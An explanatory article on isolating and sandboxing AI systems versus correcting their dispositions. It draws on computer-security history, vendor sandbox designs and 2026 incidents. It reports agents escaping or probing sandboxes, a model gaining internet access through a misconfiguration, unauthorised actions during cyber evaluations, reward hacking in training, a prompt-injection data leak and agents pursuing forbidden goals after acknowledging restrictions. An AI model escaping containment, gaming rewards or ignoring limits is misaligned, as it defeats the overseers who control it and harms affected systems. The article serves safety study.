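# Sandboxing and isolation as responses to AI systems with unsafe dispositions

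## What isolation changes and what it leaves alone

In AI safety, isolation means limiting the harm an AI system can do by limiting what it can reach. Developers use it on systems whose behaviour they do not fully trust. The other remedy is to change the system itself so that it stops behaving badly, and developers can use both. People disagree about how far developers can rely on each remedy. This question became practical when companies began to run AI models as agents, which work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser.

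Suppose a company has an agent repair some software and gives it access to one folder. Partway through, the agent tries to read files outside the folder, and the operating system refuses. The agent keeps trying other routes, and by evening the system has logged forty refusals. The agent has not read any files outside its folder, but its repeated attempts leave open whether it is safe.

The files are safe for now, but the restriction hasn't changed the agent. If someone copies the agent onto a machine without the restriction, there is no good reason to expect it to leave the files there alone.

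*Isolation* is any limit on what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever the system is inclined to do. A *sandbox*, the kind of isolation the company in the example used, is a technical environment that restricts the files, tools and networks available to a running program. Sandboxes come from ordinary computer security. A definition from 2000 in *Sandbox*, a glossary entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a system that lets an untrusted application run with only an essential set of permissions, usually with restricted access to the file system or the network. A *disposition* is a system's stable tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions have not yet arisen. *Correction* means changing the system, usually by further training, so that the unsafe tendency is weaker or gone.

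The blocked agent resembles a stock example in philosophy, a fragile glass that does not break when struck because it is packed in protective material. On one common account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the glass is still disposed to break when struck, but the packing "masks" this disposition by blocking the process that would lead from the blow to the breakage. *On Dispositional Masks* points out that bubble wrap masks the fragility even of a glass that nobody ever drops. Similarly, an agent that has never tried to leave its folder may still have the tendency to try. Correcting the agent is more like annealing, which glass-blowers use in Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) to make a new joint less fragile.

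The philosophers Choi and Gundersen reject this description. They hold that the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without packing. One could say the same of the agent, in which case the sandbox would have removed a disposition. The choice between these views has little practical importance, because both camps make the same prediction about the glass once somebody unpacks it. But for a developer who will run one model in many different places, it is more convenient to treat the tendency as belonging to the model. The nearest thing a language model has to the glass's molecular structure is its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. A sandbox leaves the weights unchanged, while further training alters them, though perhaps not in the way the developer hoped.

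### Actions, information and the model itself

The company in the example isolated its agent's actions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds AI agents, describes a sandbox as a boundary on what the agent can read, write and modify, and adds that it makes undoing the agent's actions feasible. Both features work regardless of why the agent acts.

*Containment Verification* (2026) takes isolation's independence from the AI's dispositions about as far as it can go. It separates safety methods that act on the AI itself from those that act on the containment layer between the AI and everything outside it, and then offers a mathematical proof about the layer. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, so it doesn't depend on what the AI will choose to do. It covers every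 action that the layer's interface can accept, regardless of the model's training, capability or alignment. It doesn't cover bugs in the operating system, sandbox or hardware beneath the layer, which developers have to deal with by other means.

A developer can also limit the information that reaches a system, including passwords, incoming text and facts about the sandbox itself. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, notes that credentials that never enter a sandbox cannot leak out of it, whether the cause is a careless user, an outside attacker or the model's own search for a shortcut. Similarly, a web page or shared file can carry an attacker's instructions, but an agent that never reads them cannot follow them. In the original design of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, the model ran inside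 a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) and, by Anthropic's account, was not aware that it was in a sandbox.

Finally, a developer can isolate the model itself by withholding it from release or withdrawing it. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos Preview model could do too much damage to be released. OpenAI similarly stopped the roll-out of a new model over safety concerns (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). In November, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that staff at both companies had such concerns about models still in-house. Her more than two dozen sources described a widening gap between the power of the models and human control over them.

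Withholding a model keeps the public from using it, but the company's own staff still run it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which also covers the Axios report, mentions a partial release under consideration, with advanced systems offered only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications. It also reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use carry their own risks. An unreleased model with access to a company's internal network is less isolated, in terms of what it can reach, than a released model in a well-built sandbox.

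### Where the idea comes from

The technical problem is more than fifty years old. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and fears that the program will pass the data back to its owner. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong answers as evidence, but a leak will generally leave no sign. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he cautioned that a confined program would be unable to leak but might no longer work.

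Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program makes no calls on any other program. He rejected it as impractical, because even routine requests to the operating system can carry information out. His replacement rule lets a confined program call other programs that are either confined or trusted. The operating system has to be trusted, and it must block every route by which data could escape. Lampson sorted these routes into storage that another program can later read, legitimate channels such as the customer's bill, and covert channels not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the machine's load. He doubted that any rigorous method would find all of them in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for capping its rate.

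He remarks that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" that someone can impose when the program runs. This is a good description of what a sandbox does to an AI model.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, extended the problem to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level ability across most tasks. They expected a prudent team to test such a system before using it, but worried that the test itself would be dangerous, since some goals would give the system reasons to tamper with the test environment, copy itself onto the internet or talk its operators into something harmful. Containment in their sense requires both that the system cannot interfere with its surroundings without authorisation and that the testers can trust what they observe. The second requirement is absent from Lampson, whose customer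 wanted the program's output and had no interest in its character. A container for AGI could prevent all unauthorised interference and still give testers a false picture of the system.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of controlling such a system into two kinds, which he called capability control and motivation selection. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6*, describes capability control as limiting the system's capabilities so that it cannot threaten human beings, whatever its motivations. Motivation selection means giving it benevolent, or at least harmless, motives from the start. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13*, Bostrom's methods of capability control were "boxing", which minimises contact between the AI and the outside world, incentives to cooperate,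 deliberate limits on ability or information, and tripwires that shut the system down when it crosses some boundary. He saw a drawback in most of these methods. For example, a boxed AI must have some contact with the world to be useful, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information.

Isolation and correction do not match Bostrom's division exactly. Training a model to be worse at programming, for instance, is capability control, but it doesn't limit what the model has access to or what it tends to attempt. *Option control*, a later essay, treats an AI's options as the joint product of its environment and its capabilities, and separates control over each of those from control over motivation. In these terms, isolation is control over the environment, and correction belongs with control over motivation. However, a developer who corrects a model usually starts with one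 that has already been trained, whereas Bostrom was mostly thinking about how to choose the motives in the first place.

### The arithmetic

A simple product shows where each remedy acts:

expected harm = runs × attempt rate × breach rate × damage per breach

A run is one session of the system at work. The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the system tries to cross a boundary it was given, and the breach rate is the share of those attempts that succeed. Anthropic uses a coarser breakdown with two components, how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Splitting the likelihood into attempts and breaches shows how the remedies differ. Correction lowers the attempt rate. Isolating actions or information lowers the breach rate and the damage per breach. For example, an agent that gets out of its folder does less harm if there are no passwords on the machine. Withholding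 the model lowers the number of runs.

Suppose a system carries out one million runs, tries to cross a boundary in 10% of them, and succeeds in 0.1% of those attempts. That gives 100,000 attempts and 100 breaches. Stronger isolation that cuts the success rate to 0.01% would reduce the breaches to 10, and so would training that cuts the attempt rate to 1%. On these figures, a developer could reasonably choose whichever is cheaper.

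The tie depends on the sandbox being closed in every run. Suppose the people who set up the system mistakenly leave 10,000 of the million runs open, as developers have done with real environments. Every attempt in an open run succeeds.

| Attempt rate | Breach rate behind the wall | Breaches in 990,000 closed runs | Breaches in 10,000 open runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 0.01% | about 10 | 1,000 |
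| 1% | 0.1% | about 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.01% | about 1 | 100 |

Strengthening the wall does not reduce breaches in the open runs, which stay at 1,000. Cutting the attempt rate to 1% brings those down to 100. More generally, if a fraction *f* of runs is open and the breach rate in the rest is *b*, the overall breach rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*b*, which can never fall below *f*. If the wall lets through 0.1% of attempts, only about a thousand open runs in the million would cause as many breaches as all the closed runs together.

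The example also works in the other direction. Suppose every run is closed and training has cut the attempt rate to 1% in the developer's tests, so the developer expects 10 breaches from the original wall. In use, the system meets conditions that the tests did not include, the attempt rate returns to 10%, and the developer gets 100 breaches. The stronger wall would have held the number to 10, even if no one had noticed that the correction had failed.

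So each remedy covers for a particular failure in the other, at least while the four factors stay fixed, which they don't entirely. The breach rate depends on how persistent the system is within a run. If each of the forty tries in the opening case had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. (Real tries are unlikely to be independent. A wall that stops a given approach once will probably stop it every time, so what matters is how many different approaches the system tries.) A sandbox may also lower the attempt rate a little, since an agent that sees no other folders has fewer occasions to try to open them. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a sandbox removes irrelevant material from the agent's surroundings and so changes what the model has to reason about.

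Isolation also changes how developers behave. Anthropic writes that a tight perimeter lets a company relax its oversight and run the agent unattended. That is much of isolation's commercial appeal, but if stronger isolation cuts the chance of a breach per run by a factor of ten and the company responds by allowing ten times as many runs, the expected number of breaches is unchanged. Developers also tend to widen access, which raises the damage per breach. In the same post, Anthropic says it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, a level of access it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

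The most important dependence is probably between capability and the breach rate. In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A new model could therefore look better behaved than the old one and still get out more often. In the invented example, if the new model made half as many attempts but each was three times as likely to succeed, the number of breaches would rise from 100 to 150.

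## How developers isolate AI systems in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI sell agents that work on customers' files, so they can't isolate the agents completely. For each product, they have to decide what the agent needs to access and block everything else. Both companies also isolate models that are still in training, where convenience matters less, and occasionally withhold an entire model.

### Three products, three designs

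Of Anthropic's three main agent products, claude.ai is the easiest to isolate. It is mainly a chat interface, but Claude can also write code there and run it in a container (a walled-off environment) on Anthropic's servers. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so Anthropic has to protect its own servers and protect customers from one another. The drawback of this setup is that Claude can't open files on the user's computer or keep files from one session to the next.

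A programming agent with those limits would be of little use. Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, and at first Anthropic protected that machine mostly by requiring the user's approval for risky actions. Claude could read files freely, but it had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks the company noticed what it calls approval fatigue. Users approved about 93% of requests, and the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users did, though they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working.

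Anthropic then added a sandbox that the user's operating system enforces. Claude can still read files, but it can write only inside the workspace (the project's folder), and it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, so the sandbox in effect replaced part of the human supervision, which had been working badly.

Users can still allow Claude Code to run commands outside its sandbox. A process outside the sandbox determines whether the limits apply to each command, and a tired user may approve one that should have run inside it. Anthropic accepts this risk because the typical user is a developer, who can read a command and see what it will delete.

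Anthropic did not want to assume that the office workers who use Claude Cowork could judge when to allow an exception to the isolation boundary. It reasons that if users can't judge this, the boundary should be absolute and always on. So the first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, where Claude could see only two folders on the computer, one chosen by the user and one for settings. The user can make a folder read-only, or let Claude write to it but not delete from it. Two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms sit outside its operating system, so they would still work even if the agent gained full control of that system. Unlike Claude Code, this version had no component that could grant an exception.

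Anthropic has since loosened the design. Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so the company moved the program that runs the agent outside it and left only code execution inside. It says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and connections that the code can reach. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, add-on programs that link Claude to other software on the computer. They had been hard to audit, and some needed to work with programs outside the virtual machine anyway. This second change probably matters more for isolation. Anthropic now treats local connectors like any other software a user installs, and lets a company's administrators decide which to allow.

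The virtual machine has another drawback: the isolation that contains Claude also prevents a company's security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic discovered this when corporate customers asked why their software was blocked. Administrators can retrieve logs of what the agent did, but only afterward.

Even a well-built sandbox may need some connections to the outside, and data can leak through them. Someone outside Anthropic reported that a malicious file in a Cowork folder could lead Claude to send other files from the folder to an attacker. The files left through the connection to Anthropic's servers, which Cowork needs to work. The network filter had checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests belonging to the user's own session. The virtual machine had worked as designed, and the weakness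 was in the filter, which Anthropic had built itself.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that asked it to send out login credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Its training and filters were little help because they depend on the user's intentions, and the request came from the user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have prevented the leak. Isolation is therefore useful to developers even when a model has the right disposition, because a model that follows users' instructions will sometimes carry out a harmful request from a user who has been deceived.

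Customers often can't tell how good a sandbox is. The software developer Willison (2026) complains that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard for him to know how far to trust them. He praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Customers may not even know whether the sandbox is on. GitLab, a software development platform, runs its agents inside the open-source sandbox program that Anthropic wrote for Claude Code. If that program can't start, for example because the job lacks the necessary privileges, GitLab by default runs the agent without it and logs a warning. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead.

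### One coding task inside the Codex sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also works on the user's machine, where without a sandbox it could do anything the user can. Its default limits are similar to Claude Code's, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives a reason for each.

Codex can write within the workspace so that it doesn't have to ask about every edit, but two folders there are read-only. One holds Codex's settings, and the other holds the project's version history and scripts that Git, the version-control program, can run automatically. An agent that could edit those folders might loosen its own limits or leave behind commands that run later.

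Codex can read almost any file that the user can read. Many ordinary tasks would fail if it could read only the workspace, because the tools that turn source code into a working program depend on files all over the machine. But Codex may also be able to read sensitive files, such as those containing API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves to online services.

Network access is off by default, which prevents commands from uploading anything they have read but also from downloading software that a project needs. The reading and network defaults depend on each other. Letting an agent read a file of API keys is tolerable while its commands can't directly send the keys anywhere, but much less so once the user turns the network on.

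OpenAI restricts Codex's commands in the user's existing environment, rather than running Codex in a virtual machine or a container, because many developers have customized their laptops for their work over time. Copying such a setup into a container takes effort, and some tools have to run on the laptop itself.

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix an invoicing program that prints the wrong due date on bills sent at the end of a month. She opens the project folder, which becomes the workspace, and keeps the default settings.

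Codex looks for the code that calculates the date by reading several files in the project, then part of a calendar library stored elsewhere on the laptop. The sandbox allows both. Codex corrects two lines and adds a test, again without asking, because both files it changes are in the workspace. It then runs the tests inside the sandbox, and they stop with an error because the laptop lacks a package the project needs.

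Codex tries to download the package, but the sandbox blocks the connection, so Codex has to ask the developer for permission to go beyond its limits. The developer recognises the package's name and agrees, and this time the tests pass. Codex then tries to record its work in the project's version history, but that is stored in a read-only folder, so it has to ask again.

The developer has answered two questions, and the sandbox has handled everything else. She then starts the corrected program to see whether the date is right. The program contains code that Codex wrote, and it runs outside the sandbox with all of her permissions.

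OpenAI describes a similar gap. An agent could put malicious code into a tool in the workspace, where the change might not appear among the edits the developer reviews. The developer's editor could later run that tool outside the sandbox. Limits on writing restrict where an agent can put code, but they don't stop it from putting malicious code in the places it can write to. OpenAI therefore also relies on training meant to make the model use its access as the user intends.

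An agent may have to ask for permission many times during a long task, and each time it waits until someone answers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that frustrated users of Codex switch to its "full access" mode, which removes the limits on both files and the network. A strict sandbox can therefore leave the agent less isolated than a lenient one, because users may turn the strict one off.

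OpenAI assigned a second agent to review Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox, in place of the user. In an illustrative count of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to this reviewer, which approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases. In the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who would otherwise have been interrupted 720 times.

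The reviewer approved 99% of the requests, a higher share than Claude Code's users did. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness if most requests are harmless, and Anthropic's stronger evidence is that attention fell as requests piled up. But the reviewer's approval count doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Anthropic gives error rates for a comparable feature of its own, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) decides whether to allow Claude Code's commands. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task.

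OpenAI gives its own staff fewer choices than it gives customers. An internal configuration that OpenAI has published permits only the two sandboxed modes, so staff under it can't switch to full access. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

### Training and testing environments

A model in development is a harder case because, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes, it may not yet have completed its safety and alignment training, so the developer has less reason to trust how it will use its access. Some tests also require the developer to remove protections. To measure how well a model can attack computer systems, for example, evaluators run it without the filters that would block such work in a released product. These cyber evaluations reward persistence and creativity in getting around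 obstacles, and they are run many thousands of times.

In the summer of 2026, Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cyber evaluations by outside organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company responded by pausing external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. For several weeks, it also paused its riskier environments for reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training in which scores for a model's actions shape its behaviour.

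One set of incidents happened because the people who set up the environment misconfigured it, leaving open what they meant to close. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration itself. During the pause, it moved its high-risk cyber tests into stronger isolation and added a monitor that can block a model's action and end the test. It had used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes since developing Claude Mythos Preview, and it continued this work by having unreleased models try to break out. When Anthropic reviewed transcripts of recent internal evaluations, it found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox software to reach something off limits. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which led to harm outside the sandbox.

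Anthropic also set conditions for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- The test runs in a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection leads to the model itself, and the evaluators check the configuration before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation proper, the evaluators have the model try to escape, without internet access and under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.
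- They confirm that the task has a solution.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are within bounds, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond them.

The third condition is there because an agent with an impossible task often starts looking for other ways to complete it. The fourth comes with advice to tell a model that it *should not* use the internet rather than that it *has no* internet access. In the July incidents, evaluators had told Claude that it had no access when it did, and Anthropic suspects that this led the model to doubt whether the systems it found were real. Both precautions should reduce the attempt rate by removing some of the conditions under which an unsafe disposition would show itself, but they don't change the model's weights or strengthen the sandbox.

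The drawbacks are mostly delay and narrower testing. Evaluations that need the live internet now require a separate arrangement with Anthropic, which has to judge whether the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. By the end of August, external and internal cyber evaluations had resumed, as had most RL training, but some high-risk RL environments were still waiting for manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic had begun a wider security effort in April, for which it reassigned roughly 150 product engineers and paused most new product features. The work included blocking all outgoing traffic from the company's computing clusters by default. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this effort, especially those that other organisations ran.

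Anthropic did not announce a corrected version of the models involved. It was still investigating why they had acted as they did, and its work on the causes concerned the training environments for future models. In February, it had gone further with Claude Mythos Preview, discarding three days of training and resuming from an earlier copy after signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned work.

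OpenAI responded more broadly to its own incident that summer, in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed these workloads one at a time to decide which could safely restart. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned RL run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

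OpenAI tightened its isolation in response to both the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The evidence about Astra's capability would have given OpenAI reason to isolate the model more tightly even if it had behaved perfectly. OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any work that ran untrusted code, and network controls designed so that a single failure would not open a path to the internet. It applied the strictest rules to Astra and to all cyber-related work. In mid-August, many Astra workloads were still paused until staff could move them to environments that met the new standard. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

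OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. Its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI announced changes to training alongside its isolation measures. It was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, with rewards meant to discourage unsafe behaviour and make models more honest about their actions.

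OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company restarted RL training and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Before restarting, OpenAI blocked the training environments from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it then closed. OpenAI also says the agents found no easy route to the internet that would have hidden their activity from its monitors.

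Outsiders have not yet confirmed all of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The repairs OpenAI reported for the September pause were to software, networks, monitoring and shutdown systems, and would not have changed any tendency the research model had to look for a way out.

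### Holding back a model

A developer can also keep some or all of a model's abilities from the public. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 after concluding that the model had reached the Critical level. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full cyber functions. Defenders outside the group lose a tool that could help them find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic similarly gives some cyber evaluators and early partners versions of its models with reduced safeguards.

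The reason in these cases is capability, as it was with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects a wider release of comparable models to become appropriate as defenders strengthen important systems and safeguards improve, neither of which requires the model's disposition to change.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved the model after it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Because the problem was the model's own behaviour, waiting for the rest of the world to become more secure would not address it. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the version that precedes the later stages of training, in order to train it further. This would allow another attempt at shaping the model's dispositions. Meanwhile,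 customers go without any improvements the new model would have offered.

| Measure | Trigger | What it restricts | Cost in usefulness | Change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai container | Claude runs code on servers that customers share | Access to anything outside one session's container | No access to files on the user's machine, no lasting workspace | Separate training and filters |
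| Claude Code sandbox | Users paid less attention to approval requests | Writing outside the workspace, network access | Exceptions need approval | Separate training and filters |
| Claude Cowork virtual machine | Office workers can't be expected to judge commands | Code's access to files outside chosen folders, and to the network | Slow start, poor visibility for security staff | Separate training and filters |
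| Codex sandbox | Codex would otherwise have all the user's permissions | Writing outside the workspace, network access | Downloads and other exceptions need approval | Separate alignment training |
| Anthropic's evaluation and RL measures, August 2026 | Unauthorised actions during outside cyber tests | Internet access in tests, use of risky RL environments | Weeks of delay, fewer tests on the live internet | No correction announced, investigation under way |
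| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face incident, Astra's cyber capability | RL training, research runs with code or internet tools | Two weeks without RL on models for release, longer delays for Astra | Alignment techniques at more stages of RL |
| OpenAI's September pause | Research model gained limited internet access | Training and internal use, then internet access | 11 days' delay, research without the live internet | None among the reported fixes |
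| Limited release of Astra's cyber functions | Critical level of cyber capability | Public access to advanced cyber functions | Most defenders lack the full tool | Public version refuses advanced cyber requests |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its limits | Public release | Customers go without the new model | Base model reportedly kept for further training |

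## The case for relying on isolation

Suppose OpenAI trains GPT-6.1 Astra further, and the model then stays within its limits in every test. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the model has changed or just hasn't met the conditions that set it off before. People who favor isolation therefore argue that safety should rest on the boundary around a model. Developers can't yet verify what the model is disposed to do, but they can inspect the boundary, attack it themselves and sometimes prove that it works.

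*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for isolating dangerous AI, gives several reasons to doubt that anyone can verify a model's disposition. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many for people to understand directly, and the automated tools for interpreting them are fragile. A model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer. A model can also fake compliance during training and act differently after release. Finally, the paper cites other researchers' theoretical result that some prompt will bring out an unwanted behaviour in a language model unless training removes it completely.

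*Containment Verification* ranks safety methods by how much each could guarantee. Tests of a model support claims about the inputs tried. Safety training can at best support claims about the range of inputs its designers assumed. A proof about the containment boundary can cover every action the model could request. The paper ranks ordinary sandboxes at the bottom with tests, because engineers have audited them but not proved them correct. Commercial products use these ordinary sandboxes, so for now the case for isolation rests mostly on inspection and testing. Inspection is still useful, because a developer can look up which folders an agent is able to write to but can't tell from the weights which ones it would try to write to.

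### Blocking an action without explaining it

An agent might delete a company's customer records because it has a bad tendency, misread its instructions, or followed an attacker's commands on a web page. If the agent has no permission to delete records, it can't delete them in any of these cases, so the company doesn't need to know which one applies.

Defences inside the model are less dependable than isolation, since they shape only what an agent tends to do. On one benchmark of attacks that hijack an agent's instructions, Anthropic reports that attackers succeeded against its Claude Opus 4.7 model in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went. If an agent was never given a permission, it still lacks that permission however many times attackers try.

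*Containment Verification* compares isolation with safety engineering in other fields. The control rods of a nuclear reactor drop under gravity when operators lose active control, and a relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. The comparison is fair in that a sandbox's restrictions also apply whatever the cause of an agent's behavior. But an agent may look for another way out when one is blocked, and steam does not, so engineers have better grounds for trusting a valve than a sandbox.

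Isolation can also take effect immediately. OpenAI halted research runs right after the Hugging Face incident. Correcting a model usually takes longer, because developers must first learn why it misbehaved, then retrain it and run new tests. However, mainly crude measures such as halting runs are this fast, and OpenAI took longer to move Astra to better sandboxes.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, urged companies in January 2026 to put safety and containment before full alignment, according to the news site LatestLY, though he had no finished method in mind. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that nobody he had met could give a reassuring answer about how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, whether by containing it or by aligning it. He expected both tasks to go on forever.

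Computer security offers a precedent, since operating systems have run untrusted programs for decades without anyone having to make the programs trustworthy. Memory protection, for example, keeps a program out of another program's memory whatever code it runs. Anthropic reports that the established isolation tools in its products have been dependable, unlike its own filter in Cowork. Well-resourced attackers had been testing the established tools long before AI agents existed. Anthropic first interpreted its summer 2026 incidents as operational failures, which fits the same pattern. On that interpretation, the technology was sound, and people had set it up wrongly and could fix the setup.

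The precedent is imperfect. In April 2026, researchers disclosed a flaw that had been in Linux, the operating system under many of these sandboxes, for nearly a decade. It let a program gain privileges it should not have had. Security engineers respond to such discoveries by patching the flaw and adding a second barrier behind the first, and advocates of isolation want AI developers to do the same.

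### Agents that carry on regardless

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent with good general behaviour may still fail to stop when told. Training on human preferences makes a model tend to act well in ordinary circumstances, but it doesn't give the people in charge a way to stop it. Li, Feng and Sun want developers to aim separately for *controllability*, which they define as people's ability to reliably interrupt, override, redirect or constrain a system while it runs, without making it less useful the rest of the time.

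To measure this, Li and colleagues built ControlBench, a set of 900 tasks for AI agents. Each task has an objective, a restriction, a forbidden behaviour and a criterion for deciding whether the agent engaged in that behaviour. They generated candidate tasks with a language model, using jailbreaking techniques (ways of talking a model out of its safety training). A language model filtered the candidates, and human annotators revised them and chose 150 for each of six categories of risk.

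The experiments used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It could read and write files, run commands and use the web, and it worked in a container with fake passwords and keys. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, read the complete record of each session. It could mark the session as a failure if the agent took dangerous steps before refusing in its final answer.

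Li and colleagues tested the agent alone and with two kinds of added "skills", which are written safety instructions. One set came from a public collection. A model built up the other during the experiment by drawing lessons from earlier failures, and the system chose the relevant lessons for each new task.

| Share of tasks in which the agent went ahead | Agent alone | Public safety skills | Automatically chosen skills |
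|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering information about internal systems | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Setting up lasting access to a system | 75% | 71% | 72% |

The instructions made little difference. In many failures, the agent acknowledged the restriction, added a warning and then pursued the forbidden result by other steps. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat an order to stop as a non-binding preference expressed in conversation.

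The figures support that conclusion less than they seem to. The six sample tasks that Li and colleagues print are harmful requests made under some pretext and broken into innocent-looking steps, and none shows an operator interrupting an agent's work. The 63% therefore largely measures how often GPT-5.2 goes along with a disguised harmful request, which is more relevant to hijacked agents than to well-meaning ones that won't stop. The small improvement from the skills is also uncertain, because sessions with skills were limited to 600 seconds and five retries, while the agent alone had 900 seconds and eight retries.

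More importantly, no setting included a limit that the agent couldn't ignore. The skills were text in a file that the agent read at the start. ControlBench is good evidence that telling an agent what not to do is a weak restraint, at least for this model, but it doesn't measure how much better an enforced restraint would work. Li and colleagues sketch, but haven't built, a layer that would check every tool call, keep a restriction in force for the rest of the task, and pause or end the work when necessary.

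Better training might instil a disposition to obey orders to stop, but a developer would still have to find out whether the model will obey. Li and colleagues welcome better training but want people to keep their authority over a system in the cases where its training falls short. People can revoke an agent's access without its cooperation, though someone has to decide who may do so and when. Li and colleagues also concede that heavy-handed controls could make agents much less useful.

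### A proof about the boundary

*Containment Verification* provides an enforced layer for a very simple agent, with a proof that the layer works. A language model only produces text, and separate software, called an agent framework, turns that text into file reads, payments or messages. Frameworks are ordinary programs, so engineers can prove things about them that nobody can prove about a model.

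The framework accepts only a fixed set of action types, each with details such as a file path. It compares every requested action with a policy and carries out the action only if the policy permits it. The guarantee holds only if every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the framework, a condition called *effect exclusivity*. If the agent can bypass the framework, for example by running Python code directly, the guarantee doesn't apply to what it does that way.

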